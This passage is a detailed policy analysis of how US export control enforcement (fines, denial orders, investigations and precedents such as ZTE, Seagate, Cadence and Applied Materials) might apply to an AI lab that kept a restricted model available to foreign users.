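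A lab could still be ignorant of particular facts, for example if it carefully checked every customer's nationality and a few hundred customers deceived it. BIS wrote in the guidance that it often closes isolated, good-faith mistakes with a warning letter or no action. Mistakes about the law are riskier. Applied Materials received an is-informed letter about a Chinese chipmaker but kept supplying it through South Korea on a legal theory that BIS later rejected. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) reports that the company paid the statutory maximum.

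BIS can reduce a fine for stopping the conduct at once, having a sound compliance program or giving exceptional help with the investigation. It can also reduce a fine if it would probably have granted a license, but that is hard to argue when BIS is reviewing applications with a presumption of denial, as it was in June.

A lab that reports its own violation halves the starting amount, but only if the report reaches BIS before the government has learned of the violation from another source and opened an inquiry. Self-disclosure is more useful to a lab that tried to comply and later found gaps in its screening than to one that openly defied an order and has nothing left to disclose. The lab must first notify BIS, and then has 180 days to submit a full account. If it finds a significant violation and deliberately does not report it, BIS treats the omission as an aggravating factor. BIS can still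 refer a case to the Justice Department after a lab has reported itself.

The guidelines apply only to settlements, and a company that fights the charges and loses may pay more. Even then, BIS would be unlikely to seek anything near $37 billion, which is about 150 times the Applied Materials fine, the second largest in the agency's history. A company would argue in court that such a fine, for $2 million of sales, was unconstitutionally excessive. But its lawyers could not promise the board that the worst case was $4 million, and that uncertainty would help the government in any negotiation.

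### What a denial order would do to an AI developer

A denial order can hurt a company more than a fine. Under the standard terms, the company may not take part in any way in transactions involving goods, software or technology "exported or to be exported from the United States" and subject to the EAR. It cannot apply for a license, negotiate a sale or benefit from another party's sale. The order also bars everyone else from exporting controlled items to the company, helping it obtain them abroad, or servicing exported equipment that it owns. BIS can add affiliates to the order after giving them a chance to respond.

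A denial order would first hurt an AI developer's business with foreign customers. Lutnick's letter restricted two models, but a standard denial order would cover everything the company makes that is subject to the EAR. If Commerce is right that access to a model is an export, the developer would have to cut off foreign users from all its models. Otherwise, much of its online business could continue.

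Some American customers would also have to stop using the service. The standard terms forbid anyone in the United States to obtain an item from the company if they know it will be exported. Under Commerce's view of access, a bank in New York could not buy the service and share it with its London office.

The order would also cover deemed exports, so the developer would have to keep many of its foreign researchers away from the code they work on. Suppliers could no longer send American chips to its overseas data centers or repair the chips already there.

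The standard terms do not appear to stop the developer from buying chips for use in the United States, because a processor that a supplier delivers to a data center in Texas, and that stays there, is not an item "exported or to be exported". Nor do they clearly stop the developer from selling its service to Americans who use it in the United States. BIS has taken a similar position on the Entity List, a separate blacklist. Its guidance on that list warned that a domestic sale may be a violation if the seller knows that the buyer intends to export the item without permission.

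A denial order might even bar domestic purchases, because the standard terms also forbid the company to engage in "any other activity subject to" the EAR, which is a loose phrase. A chip supplier with billions of dollars of its own exports to protect might refuse to sell until BIS had confirmed in writing that the sale was allowed. Still, a denial order would hurt an American lab much less than it hurt ZTE, a Chinese telecom company that nearly went out of business because it could not build its products without American parts. A lab with most of its customers, staff and computers in the United States could survive, though as a smaller company.

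BIS can soften a denial order by limiting it to particular products or destinations, authorizing exceptions on request, or suspending it as long as the company complies, as it did with Applied Materials. It can also act faster by issuing a temporary denial order, for up to 180 days at a time, without first hearing from the company, if the order is needed to prevent an imminent violation. A lab that announced it would keep serving foreigners would give BIS most of the evidence it needed to show that a violation was imminent.

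Other agencies may also respond. The State Department, which licenses weapons exports, may not issue licenses to a company under a denial order, and it would soon learn of the order because BIS publishes them in the Federal Register. The Defense Department can suspend a company from government contracting over export violations.

### Proposals to raise the fines

Officials wanted heavier fines well before the dispute with Anthropic. In March 2025, Lutnick promised a "dramatic" increase in enforcement, including larger penalties, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *U.S. Government Signals Intent to Increase Enforcement of U.S. Export Controls* (2025). David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, told a House subcommittee in February 2026 that the financial penalties under ECRA "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors". He compared ECRA's flat sum of about $374,000 with the maximum of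 $1.2 million under the law on military exports, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* (2026).

A bill by Representative Keith Self would close that gap. It would raise the flat sum from the original $300,000 to $1.2 million, and the alternative from twice to four times the value of the transaction (Office of Congressman Keith Self, *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 44 to 0 on April 22, 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Senator John Kennedy introduced a bill to raise the same penalties on June 24, while Fable 5 was still offline, and it went to the Banking Committee (wtfvote.us, *A bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, 2026). Legislation to raise the fines was still pending in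 September (CSIS, *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, 2026).

For the lab with 100,000 foreign accounts, Self's figures would raise the maximum penalty from $4 million to $8 million if BIS counts the month as one violation, and from $37.4 billion to $120 billion if it counts each account as one. The summary from Self's office doesn't mention any change to how BIS counts violations.

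Another bill might indirectly affect how violations are counted. In January 2026 the House voted on a measure to bring remote access to controlled items expressly under ECRA (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*). If access itself became the regulated act, BIS could more easily argue that each user who logs in is a separate violation.

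## How an export control case is detected, investigated and decided

If a lab announces that it will defy an order, anyone abroad with an account can quickly confirm that the restricted model is still available. A lab that claims to have complied but secretly keeps a few foreign customers on the model is much harder to catch. BIS is not known to have brought a case of either kind, so its likely methods have to be inferred from its legal powers and its cases about chips.

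### How BIS might learn of barred access

Physical goods leave evidence with people other than the seller. A shipment of servers has an invoice, a customs declaration, a freight company and a delivery address where an inspector can later count the machines. BIS used both records and an inspection to investigate Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia's AI chips to China. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, its agents inspected the site with Singaporean officers and interviewed the chief executive.

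Chip cases can still surface too late to stop the chips from being used. Representative Huizenga (2026), in *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*, cited a Reuters report that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips. If that is right, the model had already been trained by the time the report appeared.

When someone abroad sends a prompt to a hosted model, nothing passes through customs and no machine is left for agents to count. But the developer's servers can record more about each request than a freight company knows about a crate, including the account, the network address, the time and the model that answered. Billing data can show which country a payment card comes from. Agents could use these records to reconstruct a year of foreign use in great detail, but the developer under investigation holds them.

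Even if the lab handed over all its records, the network and payment data would not establish users' citizenship. It would be easier to prove that a lab had let its own foreign researchers use the model, because an employer has their visa papers.

Agents would also have to show which model answered a request, because one product can use more than one model. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, passed some Fable 5 requests to Opus 4.8. A dishonest lab could do the reverse and offer its restricted model abroad under an older model's name. Outsiders could only guess at this from the quality of the answers, but agents could probably tell from the lab's internal logs.

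Other companies hold some of the evidence. Cloud hosts that resell a model have customer lists and good reason to share them, since they could be liable themselves. A host that only rents out the servers sees much less. Competitors have a motive to complain and can easily test a suspicion by asking someone in London to open an account. BIS could do the same, because the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement* allows the Commerce Department to run undercover investigations and set up companies for them. An agent could pose as a foreign start-up and buy access.

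But the best source on covert violations is probably an employee. Someone has to exempt the favored accounts from the block, and because that person could face charges, they have a reason to be the first to talk. Employees also leave written evidence. The day after Applied Materials received its is-informed letter, a managing director told employees to go into "hyper drive" on South Korea, where the company was moving part of its production. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* quotes the message from documents the company handed over during the investigation.

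BIS will soon have more experience tracing remote users. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that since November 19, BIS has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that could provide substantial computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in arms-embargoed countries such as China. To enforce this rule, agents have to find out where the chips are, who rents them, and how much computing power the renters use.

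### What investigators can demand

BIS's special agents are sworn officers who can carry firearms, make arrests and execute search warrants. BIS has placed some in 15 FBI field offices, from Seattle to Savannah, to improve its coverage.

Investigators would probably find their power to demand records more useful against an AI lab than their power to make arrests. ECRA lets Commerce require books, records and any other information from anyone subject to the act, and subpoena documents and sworn testimony. If a lab refuses a subpoena, a federal district court can order it to comply and punish further refusal as contempt. A lab that withheld its access logs could therefore end up in court over the logs long before anyone ruled on whether it had broken the export rules.

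Under the same section, a person cannot refuse to comply by invoking the privilege against self-incrimination. But an individual who claims the privilege receives immunity, so prosecutors cannot use the compelled testimony against them. Agents therefore have to decide early whether they want a particular engineer as a witness or a defendant.

### From charging letter to final decision

When BIS wants to penalize a company, it can first send a proposed charging letter, which sets out the alleged violations and gives the company a chance to respond. Most settlement talks center on this draft, and no judge is involved if the two sides agree at this stage. The Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement, currently David Peters, must sign any settlement, and the company cannot appeal it.

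If the talks fail, BIS files a charging letter with an administrative law judge, a hearing officer in the executive branch. The filing stops the limitation period, which is five years according to Torres Trade Law. BIS's *Part 766* then gives the lab 30 days to answer, and any allegation it fails to deny counts as admitted. If it wants a hearing, it must ask for one when it answers. If it does not answer, the judge treats the charges as true.

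The charging letter is public from the start, but most other documents stay confidential until the case ends. A lab about to sell shares might settle just to keep the letter from being published.

BIS borrows its judges from the Coast Guard, where they mostly hear cases about merchant mariners' credentials. Both sides can demand documents and question witnesses, and the rules of evidence used in court do not apply. If some of the evidence is classified, the judge can order an unclassified summary or arrange for lawyers with security clearances to see it. Classified evidence might matter less in a case about a frontier model, because BIS would only have to prove that the lab gave foreign persons access without a license. It could do that from the lab's logs without revealing why officials thought the model was dangerous.

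The judge only recommends a decision. The parties have 12 days to comment and eight more to reply to each other. The Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security, Jeffrey Kessler, has 30 days from receiving the recommendation to affirm, modify or vacate it. Kessler runs BIS, so the head of the agency that brought the charges also makes the final decision. The lab can then seek review in a federal court. The rules set a target of one year for the whole proceeding, counted from the lab's answer to the charges, but the judge can extend it for good cause.

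### Criminal cases and the chip smugglers

BIS cannot bring or settle a criminal case. The Justice Department handles those, usually through local US attorneys working with its National Security Division. A BIS case and a criminal case can proceed over the same conduct, and a settlement with BIS does not bind the prosecutors. A lab that cooperates may get a lower BIS fine, but the documents and admissions it provides to get that reduction could help convict an executive.

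Chip smuggling is the closest field in which prosecutors have recently been active. In their joint statement, Commerce and Justice counted 17 defendants in six investigations under the current administration, involving semiconductors worth billions of dollars. *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026) cites indictments and arrests in southern Texas and central Florida.

The best-known defendant is Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. In March 2026, prosecutors charged him, a sales manager in Taiwan and an outside contractor. Prosecutors allege that the three sent servers with Nvidia chips to China through a buyer in Southeast Asia, including more than $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors did not charge Supermicro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Lawyer Says He Told Huang Right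 Away About Megaspeed Sales Block* (2026).

The official tally counts people charged, not people convicted, so it doesn't show how many cases end in conviction. The cases are also an imperfect guide to what would happen to a lab, because smugglers generally hide what they are doing, which helps prosecutors show that they knew it was illegal. If a lab openly kept its model running while it challenged the order, prosecutors would have to rely on the order to prove that its executives knew this was illegal.

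### Temporary denial orders

BIS can use a temporary denial order to stop ongoing foreign access, which an administrative case or a prosecution is unlikely to do. The order can cut off the same export privileges as an ordinary denial order, but before anyone has proved a violation. BIS staff ask the Assistant Secretary to sign it, and the company may not learn of it until it is in force.

BIS must show that the order is necessary to prevent an "imminent" violation. The eCFR's *§ 766.24 Temporary denials* defines a violation as imminent if it is either about to happen or likely. BIS can show that a violation is likely by pointing to an earlier one that was deliberate or covert, without saying when the next would occur. It must publish the order and explain why it acted without a hearing.

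The company can appeal at any time, but the order stays in force during the appeal. An administrative law judge has 10 working days to recommend a decision, and the Under Secretary, who heads BIS, has five more to make it. A lab that thought BIS had made a mistake would therefore lose about three weeks of foreign business before it got an answer.

Each order lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it any number of times if it shows that a violation is still imminent. The company can oppose a renewal and ask for a hearing, but only on whether a violation is imminent. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) changed the rule to allow renewals of up to a year for companies with a pattern of repeated violations.

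These orders can be renewed for many years. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first issued a 180-day order against the Iranian airline Mahan Airways in March 2008 and was still renewing it in 2024. It issued one against Russia's Azur Air in April 2022, without a hearing, and has since renewed it. BIS cited continuing apparent violations in both renewals, so the orders evidently had not made the airlines comply.

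An American lab would be much more likely to obey, because its executives, bank accounts and most of its servers are within reach of American courts. If it refused, the government would probably have to ask a judge for an injunction or send agents with a warrant, since the order by itself would not switch the model off.

BIS also has milder options. The eCFR's *§ 764.6 Protective administrative measures* lists suspending existing licenses, which could delay a lab waiting to install chips in an overseas data center.

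### How long cases take

| Case or step | Time |
|---|---|
| Applied Materials: from the is-informed letter to the settlement | About 5 years and 4 months |
| Applied Materials: from the last charged violation to the settlement | About 3½ years |
| Megaspeed: from the start of the investigation to November 11, 2026, with no charges reported | At least 22 months |
| Contested BIS case: from the company's answer to the final decision | 1 year (target) |
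| Liaw: from the alleged 2025 shipments to the charges | About 10 months |
| Appeal against a temporary denial order | About 3 weeks |
| Anthropic: from Lutnick's letter to the shutdown | Under 5 hours |

In the first case in the table, the earliest charged violation was more than five years old when Applied Materials settled, so the company had presumably agreed to extend or waive the five-year limitation period. A company that wanted to contest the charges would not do that. Peters has asked Congress to make the period longer.

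How much these delays matter depends on whether foreign users have access through the lab's website or a copy of the model's weights. Website access ends when the lab complies, though a slow case allows more unlicensed use before then. Weights can be copied before anyone intervenes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 13 minutes. Even an order as fast as Lutnick's would arrive too late to stop that transfer. BIS could punish the lab afterwards, and the prospect of punishment might make other labs more careful, but punishment wouldn't recover the copied weights.

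### Staff and money

Kessler told a House committee in July that his enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). The enforcement unit had 299 positions and $122 million for fiscal year 2026. For 2027, the President asked for 669 positions and $301 million, and for 65 enforcement officials stationed abroad instead of 25.

Lutnick told Congress that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Peters's figures support this, since the unit received $87 million in fiscal year 2025 and brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. But expecting agents to pay for themselves favors pursuing companies that can afford large fines, such as frontier developers.

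Congress may not provide the full amount. For fiscal year 2026, the President asked it to increase the unit's funding by 123%, but by Peters's and Kessler's figures, funding rose by about 40%. GAO, Congress's auditing office, found that BIS's overall funding had roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, but that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and worked out its staffing needs one budget at a time.

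The shortage of agents probably matters more for chips than for frontier models. Many distributors and resellers could divert a server, but only a handful of companies have frontier models, and BIS could assign a small team to each. BIS would also need people who can tell from a lab's logs which model answered a request. Kessler's budget includes $11.7 million and 38 positions for engineers and other technical experts on the licensing side of BIS, and these experts' assessments support enforcement cases. He did not say how many of them would know about AI models.

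### The Megaspeed inquiry and outside pressure

A well-connected company might also try to influence a case through senior officials. The Megaspeed investigation is the main evidence on whether that works, but it is weaker evidence than some headlines suggest.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, summarizes a New York Times report. In August 2025, while BIS agents were investigating Megaspeed, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed them saying Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The agents declined to meet and forwarded the emails to Kessler. A Commerce official told the Times that Kessler replied that they should keep following procedure strictly. Some officials nevertheless thought the contact broke procedure and might compromise the investigation. Commerce later stopped work at the request of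 the Justice Department, which took over.

Commerce and Justice published their joint statement a week after the Times report, partly to correct what they called inaccurate information. They wrote that Justice took the lead in the criminal investigation after the June 2025 inspection, and praised both departments' work. They did not say which reports they considered inaccurate, give a date or reason for the transfer, or mention Teter's emails.

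Nobody has shown that the emails caused the transfer. The Justice Department handles criminal cases, so it would have had reason to take over a serious smuggling investigation even if Nvidia had written to no one. Nobody has proven that Kessler gave Nvidia permission either, since the public evidence for this is Teter's reported claim. On the reported facts, the agents acted properly, and Kessler told them to carry on.

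Sources also disagree about when Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. The joint statement gives June 2025, but Bot Mutiny's account of Teter's interview with two House committees gives October. If October is right, Nvidia still had a customer to protect when its lawyer wrote to the agents. If June is right, the emails look more like an attempt by Nvidia to limit its own exposure, or simply to explain itself.

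The lack of visible action since then is harder to explain. No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported by November 11, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Commerce had not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist either, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). Commerce can blacklist a company if it has reasonable cause to believe the company is a risk to national security, a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Prosecutors may have asked Commerce to wait to avoid disrupting their case, but neither department has said so.

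Political influence could help or hurt an AI developer. Kessler would make the final decision in an administrative case against a lab, and he reports to Lutnick, who signed the June order to Anthropic. A lab on good terms with the administration might hope that someone would intervene privately on its behalf, while one that had quarreled with it, as Anthropic had, might doubt that it would get a fair hearing.

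Congress may find out more. The senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Foreign Affairs committees asked Lutnick to provide records of any contact between Nvidia and the investigators by December 1. Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings* reports a broader inquiry by their counterparts on two other committees. Although these Democrats are in the minority, ECRA gives them some leverage. BIS must generally keep investigation files from the public, but it has to share information it obtained under the act with a committee that has jurisdiction if either the chair or the senior minority member asks. That should cover the sales records Nvidia handed over, but it is less clear whether it covers emails between officials about how to run the case.

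## What chip and telecom companies paid for export violations

A lab deciding whether to defy a BIS order can look at what happened to companies in other industries that broke export rules. The table covers the largest recent settlements. Times run from the last violation BIS described to the settlement, except for ZTE's 2018 settlement, where they run from a false letter the company sent in July 2017.

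| Company | What it did | Civil penalty to BIS | Time | Other terms | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE, 2017 | Built networks in Iran with US equipment; destroyed evidence | $361 million, plus $300 million suspended | About 1 year | Seven-year suspended denial order; audits | Kept its American suppliers |
| ZTE, 2018 | Lied to BIS about disciplining staff | $1 billion, plus $400 million held in escrow | About 11 months | Ten-year suspended denial order; monitors chosen by BIS; new board | Main business stopped until Commerce lifted the ban |
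| Seagate, 2023 | Sold 7.4 million hard drives to Huawei | $300 million | About 19 months | Five-year suspended denial order; audits | Lost over twice its estimated profit on the sales |
| Cadence, 2025 | Sold chip-design tools to a Chinese military university | $95 million | About 4 years and 5 months | Guilty plea and $45 million forfeiture in a criminal case | Paid about three times the value of the main exports |
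| Applied Materials, 2026 | Sent chipmaking equipment to China through South Korea | $252.5 million | About 3½ years | Three-year suspended denial order; two audits; no criminal case | Paid twice the value of the equipment; responsible executives left |

BIS reached all of these penalties by agreement, so no judge decided whether they were too high.

### ZTE, the company that lost its suppliers

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, spent several years building telecom networks in Iran with American equipment, in breach of the US embargo. The Federal Register's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* (2018) gives the details. In 2011 ZTE's legal department wrote a memorandum on evading the export rules, and the chief executive approved it. In early 2016, while BIS was investigating, a team of employees destroyed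 records of the Iranian business or hid them, even from the company's outside lawyers. Each employee on the team signed a secrecy agreement with a penalty of about $150,000 for disclosure.

In March 2017 ZTE admitted 380 violations and agreed to civil and criminal penalties of $1.19 billion, shared among BIS, the Justice Department and the Treasury. It paid $892 million. BIS suspended the rest, along with a seven-year denial order that it could activate if ZTE broke the rules again.

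ZTE then got into trouble for misreporting how it had disciplined staff. It had told the government that it had disciplined, or would discipline, 39 employees and officials involved in the violations. In February 2018 BIS asked for their pay records. ZTE admitted that it had never sent the letters of reprimand it had described, and that it had paid all but one of these employees their 2016 bonus.

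On March 13 BIS told ZTE that it proposed to activate the suspended penalties. The company asked why it would risk a ban that "would effectively destroy the Company" to avoid writing some letters and cutting some bonuses. Richard Majauskas, then acting head of export enforcement, replied that ZTE's reasons for lying were irrelevant. He also declined to collect only the suspended $300 million, because paying $892 million had not made ZTE truthful and paying another $300 million was unlikely to. On April 15 he activated the denial order for the full seven years.

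American firms could no longer sell ZTE even off-the-shelf components and commercial software, according to *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018). ZTE bought chips from Qualcomm and optical parts from Lumentum, and could not quickly replace them. On May 9, 24 days after the order, ZTE told investors that "the major operating activities of the company have ceased" (Meyer, *One of the World's Biggest Phone Firms Is Stopping Operations*, 2018).

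By then Chinese and American officials were negotiating over the ban, according to Bloomberg News' *China's ZTE ceases major operations after U.S. trade ban* (2018). On May 13 President Trump announced that he was working with President Xi Jinping to get ZTE back into business and had instructed the Commerce Department to get it done. Commerce announced a new settlement on June 7 and lifted the ban in July.

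The terms were much harsher than in 2017. ZTE paid another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow at an American bank and replaced its entire board and senior leadership. For ten years it also had to employ a compliance team selected by and answerable to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018). The civil penalty totaled $1.761 billion, including what ZTE had already paid and the escrow money, which was suspended, according to BIS's official notice.

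Majauskas concluded in April that making ZTE pay more would not reform it, but by June his department, Commerce, had agreed to accept a payment along with the monitors. The ban gave Commerce a very strong bargaining position, but it could get concessions from ZTE only by agreeing to lift the ban.

### Seagate, which announced that it would keep selling

Seagate, an American hard drive maker, came closest to open defiance. In August 2020 BIS extended its restrictions on the Chinese company Huawei to some products made abroad with American technology. The only two other hard drive makers said publicly that they had stopped selling to Huawei, but Seagate announced in September that it would keep selling to the company.

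Seagate supplied Huawei with hard drives worth $1.1 billion over about 13 months, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023). It gave Huawei more than $1 billion in credit to buy the drives and became Huawei's only supplier of them. BIS's account mentions no emergency order to stop the sales. BIS imposed the $300 million penalty in April 2023, and Seagate agreed to pay it at $15 million a quarter over five years, according to AnandTech's *Seagate to Pay $300 Million Fine For Supplying Hard Drives to Huawei* (2023).

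This may offer a lab little reassurance. Whether the Huawei rule covered a drive depended on whether certain American technology had gone into the tools that made it, so Seagate had to analyze its manufacturing process to know if it needed a license. A lab with a letter naming its model would only have to work out whether giving access to the model counts as an export.

### Cadence and the customer with another name

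Cadence sells software and hardware for designing chips. Between 2015 and 2020 it exported $45.3 million of products and technology to an account in the name of Central South CAD Center. The real user was China's National University of Defense Technology, which develops supercomputers for military and nuclear weapons programs. Cadence had reason to know this, because its equipment was on the university's campus and the center shared staff with the university.

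Cadence eventually froze the account. It then committed two more violations by agreeing to transfer the contracts to Phytium, another company linked to the university, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025). Cadence admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly transferred sensitive technology, and it pleaded guilty in the parallel criminal case.

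Of the four companies, Cadence is the most useful comparison for a lab that secretly keeps a few foreign customers. Much of what it sold was software, and investigators had to establish who the real customer was. A lab would repeat Cadence's mistake if it closed a restricted customer's account and then let an affiliate take over the contract.

### Applied Materials and the limits of its precedent

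Applied Materials, a California company, makes machines for chip factories. On September 25, 2020, it received an is-informed letter requiring a license for certain sales to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. The company had been supplying SMIC with ion implanters, which fire charged particles into silicon to change its electrical properties. It applied for licenses but also moved part of the assembly to South Korea, believing this made the machines foreign.

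The company feared losing SMIC as a customer while it waited. It estimated that losing the implanter business would cost $112 million to $150 million a year in revenue, and that losing SMIC altogether would cost more than $1 billion a year. In January 2021, a managing director warned that competitors were offering SMIC immediate delivery.

Only one of the 56 charges was for breaching the is-informed letter, though lawyers often cite the case as one about defying such a letter. That charge concerned an attempted shipment in November 2020, worth $3.9 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security put SMIC on the Entity List that December, and the other 55 charges rest on that listing, according to the bureau's order. The letter mattered as evidence of what the fined company knew. But the case is a weaker precedent for punishing a company that disobeys a private letter than the size of the fine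 suggests.

BIS fined the company $252,500,300, exactly twice the equipment's value of $126,250,150. In an interview with Kharon (2026), export control lawyer Fisher-Owens attributed the amount partly to a lack of mitigating facts and partly to a belief that big companies ignore small penalties. Even this maximum fine was not very large for the company, equaling about three and a half days of sales at its fiscal year 2022 revenue of $25.8 billion.

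Seagate, by contrast, paid about 14% of its legal maximum of roughly $2.2 billion. These two cases are a poor basis for predicting a lab's fine. Fines in smaller cases are more regular. *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Exyte, a German engineering company, paid $1.5 million, when the maximum was over $5 million, after reporting its own violations involving a SMIC subsidiary and goods worth about $2.85 million. The fine was close to half the value of the goods, which is the starting point in BIS's guidelines for an ordinary case that the company reports itself.

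The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the Applied Materials fine as its second-highest ever in *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). That ranking must leave out ZTE, whose penalty was about seven times as large. It presumably covers only cases without an accompanying criminal settlement, since BIS had called Seagate's penalty its largest "standalone" one.

Applied Materials had disclosed grand jury subpoenas, but the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission both closed their investigations without action, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026). A likely reason is that willfulness would have been hard to prove. BIS itself wrote that Applied Materials had misunderstood the rules, an excuse that Cadence's employees did not have.

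Applied Materials also faces lighter conditions than ZTE did. BIS can activate the suspended denial order only if the company fails to pay or fails to complete two audits on time. The compliance employees and senior executives responsible for the shipments no longer work at the company.

### What Nvidia lost by obeying

Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, has received similar letters and obeyed them. In 2022 Commerce told the company it needed a license to sell its most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia moved some testing and distribution out of the country, according to NBC Miami, and designed weaker chips, including the H20, that stayed within the limits.

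On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a license. Nvidia (2025) said in a securities filing that officials were concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and that the requirement would last for the "indefinite future". Because Nvidia had designed the H20 mainly for China, it had few other buyers for its inventory.

Obeying was expensive. In its results for the quarter, Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for excess inventory and purchase commitments, and said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20 products. It expected to lose about $8 billion more in sales the following quarter. These actual and expected lost sales total about $10.5 billion in less than four months, more than 40 times the Applied Materials fine. Nvidia could bear the loss, since it still made a net profit of $18.8 billion in the first of those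 quarters.

Breaking the order might have cost Nvidia more than obeying it. If Nvidia had shipped the $2.5 billion of H20s anyway, BIS could have sought a $5 billion fine.

Nvidia lobbied instead, and the administration reversed its H20 policy after about three months (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such chip sales to China. By late 2025 the President was willing to allow sales of the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, which his officials had stopped in April.

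Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described that negotiation to members of Congress in December 2026. Trump first asked for 50%, Huang suggested 15%, and Huang accepted when Trump decided on 25%, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*. In January 2026 the government began reviewing H200 applications individually. It imposed a 25% tariff on the chips, which a Taiwanese company makes, when they entered the United States on their way to China. Commerce later approved the sale of nearly 580,000 of them.

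Nvidia regained permission to sell chips to China but recovered little of its market there. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, and then stopped shipping, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) also reported that Nvidia left further sales out of its forecast. Nvidia gave no reason for stopping, but Beijing had been restricting imports, and about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. In the quarter when the 2025 notice arrived, Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s before receiving it.

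If the government collected its 25% on the full price, it received about $600 million from that quarter's lawful sales, twice the penalty Seagate is paying over five years for unlawful sales.

Anthropic also negotiated its way out of a license requirement, in 18 days, by making promises about testing and information rather than paying money. Both companies complied before they negotiated, and neither fully regained its earlier position. Nvidia now owes a share of its sales, and Anthropic has accepted obligations that cover models it has not yet built.

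### What carries over to an AI lab

BIS fined Seagate, Cadence and Applied Materials for past sales to identified Chinese buyers. An order covering a model already in use, however, is meant to end foreign access immediately. If a lab kept a restricted model available for 13 months, as Seagate did with its drives, and BIS took another 19 months to settle, the lab would probably have replaced the model before it paid anything.

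The buyers' identities also matter. In the Cadence case, BIS could point to a university that works on nuclear weapons, and in the other cases to companies that the government had publicly identified as security risks. The June order covered every foreign person, so if a lab defied an order like that, most of the users BIS could list would be ordinary people and businesses in friendly countries. Without a dangerous buyer, BIS would have a weaker case for a very large fine.

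Fines like those in past cases would do little to deter a frontier developer. Seagate's $300 million fine equals a little over two days of Anthropic's revenue at its early June rate. Applied Materials risked its fine for business it valued at more than $1 billion a year, although its managers seem to have thought their actions were legal. A lab with large foreign sales might feel the same pressure to protect them, particularly if competitors under no such order could take its customers.

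ZTE's case is more relevant to a lab that has settled with BIS than to one that has not. ZTE lost its suppliers because it lied about keeping its settlement promises, and BIS did not have to prove any new illegal shipments. A lab that had settled on similar terms would have to be careful that what it told BIS was true, for instance about which accounts it had closed or whom it had disciplined. Anthropic is safer than ZTE was because it has never admitted a violation and is not under a suspended denial order.

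### Would Washington cut off a leading American lab?

ZTE's executives had warned that a ban would destroy the company, and within a month of the ban it had stopped operating. The President then decided that he did not want the company destroyed. A leading American lab might expect at least as much leniency. Its domestic customers, investors and perhaps government agencies would ask for relief, and officials who worry about Chinese competition would not want it to lose its foreign business to Chinese developers. BIS suspended the denial orders against Seagate and Applied Materials from the start, which suggests it prefers to keep large American exporters in business and under supervision.

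A lab has good reasons not to rely on this. Because a denial order would hurt an American lab less than it hurt ZTE, the government could keep the order in place for longer. The country also has several frontier developers, so the government could pressure one company without losing the technology. When Anthropic's two best models went offline in June, OpenAI and Google were still selling theirs.

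Commerce also does not need to use its heaviest sanction. It can restrict one or two models and leave the rest of the company alone, as it did with Anthropic in June. A lab's importance might rule out a seven-year ban on everything it makes, but Anthropic's importance did not prevent an order against the models that mattered most.

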